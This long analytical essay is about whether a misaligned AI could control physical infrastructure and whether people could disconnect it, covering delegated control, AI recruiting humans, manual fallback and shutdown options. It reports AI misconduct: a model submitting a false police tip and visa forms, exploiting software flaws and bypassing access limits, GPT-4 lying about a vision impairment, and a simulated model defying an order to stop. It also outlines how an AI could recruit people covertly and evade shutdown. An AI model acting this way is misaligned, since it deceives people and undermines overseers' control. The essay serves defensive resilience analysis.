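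Cutting these connections would make the machines harder to take over, but also harder to stop. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, note that shutting down a fleet might require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would let the owner stop every robot at once, but it would also let an intruder reach them all. One option is a connection that can only tell a robot to stop, along with a physical switch on the robot. An intruder could still use that connection to halt the fleet, but not to make the robots do anything else.

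### Halting a supply chain and running one

An AI can halt a supply chain by breaking just one step that the others depend on, but to run one for its own purposes, it has to keep every step going and fix whatever goes wrong. The attacks on Maersk, Colonial and JLR are evidence of how easily a supply chain can be halted. None of the attackers made a port or a factory produce anything for them.

An AI might not need to run much itself, because it could buy what it wanted like any other customer. Suppliers do not usually ask why a company needs pumps or computer parts. This would work as long as people were willing to trade, so an AI planning to rely on it would have good reason to avoid disrupting supply chains. A NotPetya-style attack, for example, would also delay spare parts for the AI's own data centres.

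If people refused to cooperate, or were no longer there, the AI would have to do their work. A few stages of mining and manufacturing already need hardly anyone on site. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots make other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. But people maintain the trucks and railways in Australia, and someone has to supply Fanuc's factory with parts and take the finished robots away.

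These successes involve repetitive work in places built for machines. Repairs are harder to automate because each breakdown may be different. In his discussion with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee guessed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine tasks but still needed people at night in case a machine broke. He also said that companies often choose not to automate the last step of a job because a simple robot may do 90 percent of it cheaply, and having a person bring the robot a box of parts costs less than building one that can walk over and get them.

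The remaining people are also spread along a long supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries, and ASML's engineers help keep it running. Much of the purest quartz used in making silicon for chips comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, and the larger producer, Sibelco, restarted about two weeks later. Chipmakers had stocks, but people had to clear the roads and restore power before the quartz could move again.

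An AI in charge of every computer in that chain could have found the damage and ordered the replacement parts, but it would still have needed crews in Spruce Pine with vehicles, chainsaws and cable. General-purpose robots could reduce this dependence on people, especially if companies deployed millions of them for repair work as well as for carrying boxes. Alt and colleagues also worry that people will forget how to do the work as workplaces come to suit machines. Losing those skills would make people more dependent on AI.

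Until then, an AI would need most of the existing workforce to run a supply chain. The simplest way to keep people working might be to pay them on time and send them instructions that look like the ones they already follow.

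## Access that people grant: delegated control and human intermediaries

A company that has an AI write instructions for its staff also gives the AI a connection and a login, so the AI does not have to forge instructions or break in. An AI that nobody has installed can still hire or persuade people to act for it. Either way, the AI might affect equipment that has no network connection by working through people.

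### Handing over control

Duncan Sabien argues in *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that people would already have put a superintelligence in charge of the power grid and the financial system, so it would not need to seize them. Sabien asks how an AI with harmful goals would get so much authority, and sets aside how it might come to have those goals.

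Sabien describes how early safety researchers debated whether developers would keep advanced AI systems off all networks, with one text channel to a few supervised staff. Instead, developers let their models write and run code, often with hardly any oversight, and customers connect the models to every tool and database they have. They do this because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. Once everyone has made an improvement like that, people come to expect it.

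The first AI able to threaten humanity will probably be the most capable one around, which is also the one organizations most want to use. Sabien concludes that it will probably be running much of the economy by the time it becomes dangerous, and doubts that people could then agree to switch it off.

Sabien's essay describes two investment firms with equally good AI. At the first, a team studies every recommendation, asks the AI to explain it and runs simulations before anyone trades. The second firm does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can complete hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Sabien also thinks people could not fully check a superintelligence's plans even if they had the time, much as a chess novice can't tell why a grandmaster made a move.

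### Does competition punish caution?

The example assumes that the AI is reliable. A firm with unreliable software quickly loses out to competitors, as Knight Capital's accident showed. But a firm whose AI traded well for years while pursuing some other goal would have no losses to alert anyone to the problem.

Competition is also stronger in some industries than in others. A fund can lose its clients to a bolder rival within months. A town's waterworks has no rival, and its managers have more to fear from one contaminated batch than to gain from cutting staff. The argument is therefore more convincing for finance and logistics than for water and electricity networks, although those networks buy much of their equipment and software from companies that do compete.

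Google's later work on cooling partly supports Sabien. At first the AI only made recommendations, which staff found too much effort to carry out. In 2018 Google let the AI adjust the cooling itself, every five minutes. But the local control system checked each instruction against engineers' safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. A company can evidently stop approving individual actions and still restrict what the AI can do. Setting such limits is fairly easy for a cooling system, because engineers know which temperatures are safe. It would be much harder for a plan to cure cancer that no person fully understood.

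The claim about timing is less certain. A developer has a new model before its customers do, so the first dangerous system might have few connections outside the developer's own computers. Customers could adopt it soon afterward, though, because AI also makes it easier to replace one system with another, as Sabien points out.

### Losing influence without a takeover attempt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could hand over control to AI without any AI planning to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions can carry on without most people and have less reason to look after them. The effects can reinforce one another, for example if companies that employ hardly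 anyone use their wealth to change the law.

Workers replaced by machines lose the ability to bargain by refusing to work. In October 2024, US dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won an offer of about 62 percent more pay over six years. They could bargain because ships could not unload without them. The other main issue in the dispute was automation. Dockworkers replaced by machines would still be able to vote, but they could no longer close the ports by striking.

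People could lose influence to AI even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, so this does not require misalignment in the usual sense. The idea is also hard to test, since people can lose influence for many other reasons. Elections, property rights and courts might protect people after their labour had lost its value, but how well they did so would depend partly on whether the officials who ran them had also come to rely on AI.

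In a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. But people would first have to be able to recognize such a system, and a misaligned AI might argue about ethics just as well. A reader of the LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* pointed out that even with a good AI, institutions can remain formally intact while the people in them lose the competence to take back control.

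### How much authority AI has now

Most AI in industry still advises people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, describes typical uses at each level of a plant. Close to the machinery, predictive models check for early signs of faults. Some modern controllers run small models, for instance to balance loads. Large language models are mostly found in the business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

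Practice in other settings is similarly mixed.

| Setting | AI mostly advises on | Software acts without waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | Faults and maintenance | Some controllers balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| Power grids | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Conventional programs adjust power stations every few seconds; trading software charges and discharges some batteries |
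| Hospitals and clinics | Suspicious areas on scans | Some insulin pumps adjust doses; some eye-screening systems give a result without a specialist |
| Finance | Research and possible fraud | Trading programs place orders; some AI agents act within set limits |

Much of the software in the last column is older and simpler than an AI agent. Grid operators automated second-by-second adjustments decades ago because no person could keep up. A program like that can only do the one task it was built for. An AI agent with the same authority might also read the staff's email and the maintenance records, and could choose when to misuse that authority.

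Medicine has gone further than most fields. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for some long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. This loosening of oversight as confidence grows is much as Sabien would predict, but the trial still excludes some riskier drugs, such as pain medication.

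In finance, very few of the British firms in the October 2026 survey had given AI agents broad autonomy. So far, people have given AI many narrow powers but few broad ones. This neither confirms nor refutes the two forecasts, which are about much more capable systems. The Google and Utah cases show that approval of each action can be the first safeguard that people remove, even when nobody is being reckless.

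### Limiting an AI that has been let in

The nine agencies' voluntary guidance has four principles. Owners should understand AI's particular risks, check that they have a good reason to use it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Many of the risks CISA lists are practical. A model may become less accurate after the plant changes its production process. False alarms can distract operators or cause a needless shutdown, and operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Gathering a plant's data in one place helps in training a model, but the agencies warn that it also lets an intruder plan a more precise attack.

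These risks are mainly malfunctions, intrusions and overreliance. Stix and colleagues propose limits that would also apply to an AI with goals of its own. Researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so the proposal concentrates on three things an owner can decide:

- Deployment context: whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
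- Affordances: whether the AI needs each tool for its task, and what else it could do with that tool.
- Permissions: the least authority with which the AI can do the job, and what the owner gains and loses by reducing human oversight.

An AI that predicts pump failures at a waterworks needs to read the pumps' sensors and report its findings, but it does not need a login that can change the pumps' speed. If it can also file repair orders, it can send a technician to turn a pump off. An owner who counted only the AI's connections to machinery would miss this indirect control.

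Stix and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more tools or permissions. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI's authority until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. A malfunction could then be enough to trigger that loss of control. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, so the limits would have to hold indefinitely.

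That is a lot to expect of limits that cost money, since a company that restricts its AI may lose business to one that doesn't, as the careful investment firm did. The policies on acceptable deployments that the proposal calls for could help if they bound every competitor equally.

### Claude and the public web forms

Owners can also overlook a way for an AI to act. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a tip in which it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

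Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Stix and colleagues want owners to look for such gaps by asking what else a tool makes possible. Finding them all is hard when the tool is a web browser, because every online form is another possible action.

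The tip did very little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. But Anthropic did not discover the incident until 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

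Claude had also submitted forms to the US State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. A State Department official correctly said that nobody had hacked its systems. The case matters here because the model didn't need to hack anything to use a form that was open to everyone.

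A public form lets a stranger reach an institution and gives them a little authority over its staff, who are supposed to read what arrives. If the staff believe a message, they also carry out the physical actions it calls for. In December 2017, a man used only words, in a hoax emergency call, to send armed police to a house in Wichita, Kansas, where an officer shot and killed a man who had nothing to do with the caller.

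The Philadelphia and State Department cases don't show how many false submissions would get through if an AI tried to make them convincing. Claude left the name and contact fields on the tip form blank. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That is plausible given the task, but Anthropic is judging its own product.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these submissions alongside cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on fetching web pages. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. An AI can do this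 without a hostile motive, and the same behavior could be dangerous in a plant where the restriction is a safety limit.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in the company's own tests. The White House responded that AI companies must report such incidents, but Curi and colleagues note that it did not make clear what the penalties would be.

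### AI systems that recruit people

The best-known case of an AI recruiting someone dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model and gave it some help, though the episode is often told as if the model had acted alone.

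AI agents have since persuaded people to do things in person. In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, organized a story reading in a San Francisco park. They had hoped for 100 people, and about 23 came. A volunteer also agreed to host the event out of interest in the project, without being paid or deceived.

In another experiment that year, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and could ask staff from the company Andon Labs to refill the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff kept the shelves filled, but the shop lost money. In 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, where an AI manager called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two employees. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the legal employer because Luna lacked the legal standing to do either.

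The website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly for errands. It soon had far more people offering to work than jobs. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, signed up and earned nothing. Nobody hired him by the hour, even after he cut his rate. One agent accepted him to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the job turned out to be publicity for an AI company, and the agent kept messaging him when he stopped replying. Another job, putting up flyers, fell through after he had set out to collect them. Agents can now hire people through the service, but there is little sign yet that they have used it to accomplish much.

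In all these cases, people had set the AI's goal or arranged the experiment. Evidence that an AI might recruit someone for its own purposes comes mainly from simulations. Anthropic has described simulated deployments in which a model pursued its own motivation against a user's instructions, including by steering a human coworker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports another simulation, in which Claude found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop, and it helped an employee blow the whistle. Researchers constructed the scenario deliberately, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice. But it suggests that an AI may not need to deceive people to get their help if they agree with its cause.

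### Strangers who pay by message

Human criminals and governments have much more experience directing people they never meet. In 2020, someone on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, to represent a foreign company in the United States. She ended up keeping dozens of laptops at home so that North Korean workers could log in through them and appear to be in America. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in about $17 million before the authorities stopped it. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

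People have also committed violent crimes for online contacts. Dylan Earl, a young British man, made contact with Russia's Wagner Group on Telegram and then recruited others to set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. They carried out the attack in March 2024, and police arrested the group before it could carry out further plots.

An AI can also send messages and make payments, so these cases seriously weaken the idea that it can't reach equipment without a network connection. Taking a pump off the network means an AI needs a person for each action, which is slower and riskier for the AI but still possible. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to find that person and keep them working.

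### Where human help fails

An AI with access to somebody's account can easily pay for an occasional errand, but establishing trust with the worker is harder. A worker who has never heard of the employer may want the money first, and an AI that pays first may get nothing in return. It can ask for photographs as proof, but the worker could fake them, and an unskilled worker may mistakenly believe they have closed the right valve. Rogers's experience suggests that agents are still poor employers in more ordinary ways too.

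Secrecy gets harder with every person involved. Suppose each helper has a 1 percent chance of reporting the scheme, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90 percent with ten helpers, 37 percent with 100, and roughly 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. An AI could improve its odds by dividing the work into errands that each look innocent, since a courier who delivers a box of pump parts has nothing suspicious to report. But somebody has to assemble the pieces, and that person is likely to see more of the plan. For a report to stop the scheme, the authorities also have to believe it and act in time, which they may not do if it describes only one strange job.

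The number of people an AI needs therefore matters a great deal. A single act of sabotage might need two or three, and the Earl case shows that such people can be found. Running a country's waterworks by telephone would take thousands of people every day, and Cotra and Lee's society of workers with earpieces might need far more. At that scale, an AI would need people either to accept its authority openly or to be too afraid to resist.

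People can also refuse, and are most likely to when the harm is obvious and they would have to cause it themselves. A pump attendant would refuse a caller's request to poison the town's water. Refusal is a much weaker safeguard against a request to close a valve for maintenance, because attendants do that all the time.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the AI already assigns work for an organization. An AI that manages a utility's maintenance, for example, can send instructions through the usual system to employees whom the utility vets, trains and pays. The work looks ordinary to the employees, so they have no reason to keep it secret. Millions of delivery and taxi drivers already go where an app sends them, and few ask whether a person chose the address. A technician would have to notice that something was wrong with the work order itself, and would need someone other than the AI to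 ask about it.

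## Running by hand, and the cost of disconnecting

People can limit the harm a misaligned AI causes if they notice it and can run the service themselves. This is true whether the AI acts through a pump or through a technician who trusts its work orders. Digitization makes limiting the harm harder, because software can act on more equipment and people get less practice working without it. How long an AI's effects last therefore depends partly on manual fallback, the tested ability to run an essential service by hand when its software is lost or distrusted.

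### Western Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at Ukrainian electricity companies saw their cursors start to move by themselves. Intruders were opening circuit breakers remotely, and the operators' keyboards and mice had stopped working. The attackers hit three companies within half an hour and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff.

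The attackers also tried to make the blackout last. They changed passwords, wiped computers and arranged for the backup power to fail in some of the companies' buildings. They ruined the devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers from the control room even after it was repaired. At one company, thousands of fake calls kept customers from reporting that their power was out.

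The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that one company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours. In most places the power was back in less than six hours. But the hardest-hit companies then spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks, Sobczak and Behr report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016).

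None of the companies had a plan for this kind of attack, but they restored power by running their networks manually. ICS-CERT credits their quick recovery to their experience of working this way, and warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. SANS and E-ISAC think the companies made attractive targets because they had automated enough for someone to open their breakers remotely.

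They were also fortunate. The day was unusually mild for December, and the region was used to power cuts, so hospitals had their own generators. The number of substations was also manageable. If a company has 25 crews and 50 dark substations, each crew makes two trips, but with 5,000 substations each would have to make 200.

### An aluminium company and a hospital network

On 19 March 2019, ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium and energy company. It hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites, according to Sectra's *The attack towards Norsk Hydro ASA*. The company had to report the crime to the police by text message, and its employees turned to WhatsApp, as Maersk's staff had two years earlier. Hydro had practised for a cyberattack but "hadn't envisaged something of this scope", a company spokesman told Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, in the interview *Ransomware taught key lessons*.

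Two days after the attack, Hydro reported that its energy and alumina businesses were running normally, as were its smelters, though with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts, was at about half its capacity and was supplying customers partly from stock. According to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*, the division makes tailored products for more than 30,000 customers. That probably explains much of the difference, because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while workers making parts to order need to know what each customer wants.

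BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*, citing Microsoft's account, reports that staff at some Hydro plants worked with pen and paper, and that former employees who remembered the older processes came back to help. It argues that companies should measure the limits of manual fallback, including how long the workarounds could last and how much unfinished paperwork built up behind the production figures. The attack cost Hydro more than £25.5 million in less than a week, according to TWinFM's *Anatomy Of A Cyber Attack* (2019). Hydro reported no safety incidents.

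Hospitals depend even more heavily on records. On 20 May 2025, a ransomware attack cut Kettering Health, a network of 14 medical centres in Ohio, off from its patient records. Staff kept charts on paper. The network cancelled elective procedures, and some ambulances had to go elsewhere. It restored the core of its records system on 2 June, almost two weeks later. Doctors could still examine and treat patients, but a blank paper chart doesn't show a patient's drug allergies.

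| | Ukrainian utilities, 2015 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Kettering Health, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment they needed | Breakers that a person can close on site | Machines that run without the company network | Medical equipment that works without the records system |
| Records they needed | Which breaker feeds which line | What each customer has ordered | Each patient's history and medicines |
| Staff they needed | Crews used to switching by hand | Workers who knew the manual procedures, including some who had left | Nurses and doctors able to keep paper charts |
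| What suffered | Remote control, for months | Made-to-order production | Elective procedures and some emergency care |

All three organizations could also rely on outside services that were still working. Kettering could send patients to other hospitals, and Hydro's staff could use the mobile phone network. An attack on many sectors at once would remove some of that help.

### How the ability decays

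The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives the person little practice, but the machine usually fails when something unusual has happened, so the person needs more skill than the old manual job required. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by hand, but later generations would not have. Hydro could call on people from the earlier generation, but they will not always be available.

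Later studies have measured the skills people lose when they rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

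AI may erode skills in the same way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The drop came within months, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes at the centres might explain part of it.

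The pilots' results suggest that a waterworks attendant would probably remember how to turn a valve but might forget which valve to turn, or what would happen downstream. Utilities also now use AI to predict and diagnose faults, so attendants may lose the thinking skills before the manual ones.

Manual equipment and records disappear too. An owner who replaces a pump may not pay for a hand wheel on the new one, and a paper diagram becomes misleading once someone moves the pipes. Some newer sites, such as the unstaffed substations at Polish wind farms, never had a manual mode.

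### Testing whether people can take over

A manual may say that staff will switch to manual operation, but that doesn't show that they can. One published proposal, written for chemical plants, would make owners prove it with tests like these:

- The operator at the console can switch the AI off when agreed warning signs appear, without asking a distant AI team.
- Staff bring the unit under stable manual control within a set time, such as 30 minutes.
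- They run it for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed limits on errors.
- Managers record how many of the staff have taken part in such a drill.

After a real failure, people would keep running the unit and the AI would only give advice until engineers had found the cause. The plant would then restore the AI's authority.

These tests would reveal a good deal about skill loss, especially if managers ran them on an ordinary night shift instead of picking their best operators. But they cover only the case where the AI is gone and the plant's conventional controls still work. The Ukrainian operators had lost theirs. ICS-CERT sets the stricter standard that a utility's plan should assume its control system is actively working against safe operation. This assumption is better for a misaligned AI, because the AI might have altered the controllers before anyone switched it off.

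SANS and E-ISAC recommend preparations that would help in that case: keeping protected copies of the programs that controllers run, rehearsing cutting off remote access, and being able to operate the grid as separate islands that crews can restore one at a time. But a 72-hour drill can't show whether a utility has enough staff to run manually for months, as the Ukrainian companies did.

### Would people agree to switch it off?

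Being able to work without an AI is useful only if people are willing to disconnect it. In the MIRI essay *Takeover Not Required*, Duncan Sabien explains how people might hand control to AI and why they might not take it back.

When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost work and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Switching off an AI that society relied on would cost far more, and people would first have to agree that it was dangerous. Sabien expects organized opposition to any shutdown that would kill people and cost billions of dollars, and doubts that political leaders worldwide would all defer to one group of experts.

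Disconnecting AI would also do more harm with each new generation. In Sabien's example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level everyone used to accept, but it would now look like killing 100 patients a week. Sabien therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", meaning one that is physically possible but that we shouldn't expect people to take.

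The Edison story is weak evidence because it concerns a tribute, which would not have protected anyone. Governments have quickly shut down economically important systems when they believed the danger was real. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered all civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so within hours. In 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses for weeks or months because of Covid-19, despite fierce opposition. But both decisions came after people had started dying. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was ready to act might give no such warning, so Sabien's argument is more convincing about a precautionary shutdown than about a response to an open attack.

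To illustrate the harm a shutdown might do, Sabien cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which affected some 50 million people and may have killed as many as 90, and the 2021 power failure in Texas, which killed about 700 according to an estimate of excess deaths (the state's official count was 246). Those people died because they lost electricity, which is not the same as losing an AI that helps to manage it. If the staff can run the grid without the AI, switching the AI off would waste some fuel and money but need not cut off anyone's power. If they have forgotten how, disconnecting the AI could cause a blackout, and Sabien's comparison would be fair.

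### RAND's options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's extinction study, considers three drastic measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer finds serious problems with all of them.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, but long power lines would pick up the pulse, so people might lose electricity while much of the AI's hardware survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

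Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. The United States has more influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of its 12 central operators are American. But the directory is mainly a convenience for people, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organize that work without the internet.

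Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would spread and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A program restricted enough for people to control might also be too weak to defeat the AI.

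These findings support Sabien's pessimism, but they apply to an unusually hard case. Vermeer assumes the AI has already spread worldwide, or soon will, and can keep working without human maintainers. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and says these would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether a company or government could stop a misaligned AI that was still running in a few known buildings. Vermeer recommends agreeing on plans with other countries and organizations before a crisis, because coordinated local action looks more promising than anything one country could do alone.

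### Acting on a weak warning

Emergency planning for such a crisis is at an early stage. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, corrections no longer work and few ways to contain the harm remain.

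A government would have to disconnect systems at level 3 or 4, when experts might still disagree about the danger, because waiting for level 5 would be too late. The scale could help it decide when to worry, but not which systems to disconnect or who should run them afterwards. The institute plans to publish measures for reducing the risk at a later date. Governments may also not know who is attacking them. In RAND's exercise on an attack by rogue AI agents, identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need.

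The longer people can manage without the AI, the weaker a warning can be and still justify disconnecting it. In an invented example, a region hears that the AI running its utilities may be hostile. Disconnecting the AI and checking the equipment would take ten days. While staff run the utilities by hand, the region loses 1 unit of output a day. Once they are exhausted, services start to fail and losses rise to 20 units a day. Leaving a hostile AI connected would lose the region 1,000 units.

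| Days the region can run by hand | Cost of disconnecting for ten days | Disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is hostile exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + (8 × 20) = 162 | 16.2% |
| 7 | 7 + (3 × 20) = 67 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |

If officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that the AI was hostile, a region that could last two days would do better to leave it connected, while one that could last seven days would do better to disconnect it. The table assumes that disconnecting always prevents the harm. If disconnecting worked only half the time, each percentage in the last column would double.

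A region with more endurance could also tolerate more false alarms, which might make officials less afraid to act. It would be harder to blackmail too, since a threat to cut off the water would frighten people less if they could pump it themselves. These are specific reasons to invest in resilience, which Jackson (2026) argues should be a core part of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

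To stay able to run by hand for long periods, utilities would have to pay every year for drills, spare equipment and staff who seem unnecessary on a normal day. Some services have no realistic manual version. Cash can replace small card payments, but clerks could not settle a day's share trading by hand. Disconnecting a waterworks also doesn't stop the AI, which may be running in a data centre hundreds of miles away.

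### What AI needs from people

That data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, so people might be able to outlast an AI that depended on these supplies, though the parts would run out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of these with little human help, but it couldn't replace a broken chip. An AI with plenty of hardware could therefore lose machines for months, perhaps years, before the losses seriously impaired it.

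Losing electricity would stop it much sooner. Many data centres keep only a day or two of diesel for their backup generators before they need a delivery. But a blackout across a whole region would also hurt people, and hospital generators run out of fuel too. Cutting off only the data centre would be better, and this is often feasible because the largest ones tend to have their own substations, so a utility can disconnect them without blacking out the neighbours.

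If the AI could interfere with the utility's remote commands, a crew would have to open the breakers on site and make sure nobody could close them remotely. Crews in western Ukraine used much the same skills and equipment to restore power. A utility that had kept both could disconnect a data centre in the time it took a crew to drive there.

This advantage has limits. An AI might have copies in several countries, and the authorities in one of them might refuse to act. Some new data centres have their own gas-fired power stations, so a crew would have to shut off the fuel or get into the site. The advantage would disappear if AI became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, which is close to what Vermeer's scenario assumes.

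## Deliberate non-digital barriers as a safeguard

Staff who can run a plant by hand can restore service after an attack, but they cannot quickly replace a wrecked turbine. To prevent such damage, owners can keep non-digital barriers, which are mechanical devices, paper records or human steps that stop software from completing an action by itself. Examples include relief valves that open under pressure and the keys that officers turn to launch a nuclear missile.

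Engineers introduced many of these barriers to prevent accidents, long before hacking was a concern. In the 2010s, some American security specialists began arguing for keeping or restoring them as protection against cyberattacks. They were thinking mostly of hostile states and criminals, but a barrier such as a relief valve would also work against an AI, because it opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the pressure to rise.

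### Giving up some digital features

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early case for such barriers in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). He argues that the features that make computers useful also make them insecure. For example, intruders can exploit the connections people use to work together and corrupt software that is designed to be easy to change. Since no defence can fully secure a complex system, he wants the government to accept less speed and convenience in the systems that national security depends on.

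Danzig recommends giving a critical system only the computing it needs for its main job, an approach he calls "a strategy of abnegation" (FCW, *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security*, 2014). His example of the opposite is the office printer, which can often communicate with other devices online without its owner knowing. The summary reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security* also recommends adding people and non-digital parts to critical systems, and leaving less important systems unregulated.

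In an interview with Walsh (2015, *Danzig*), Danzig said power companies could run their operations digitally but should keep at least some of their safety systems analog. With an analog gauge, an attacker "can't control both your system and your ability to perceive your system". Stuxnet controlled both at Natanz. A gauge with its own wiring would have shown the real gas pressure to anyone who checked it.

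Danzig counts people as analog components too. A computer might approve requests for new passwords automatically until it received ten times the usual number, and then pass them to a person. Danzig expects this to make an attack harder and perhaps easier to notice, but not to stop a determined, well-funded attacker.

### Backups that fail in different ways

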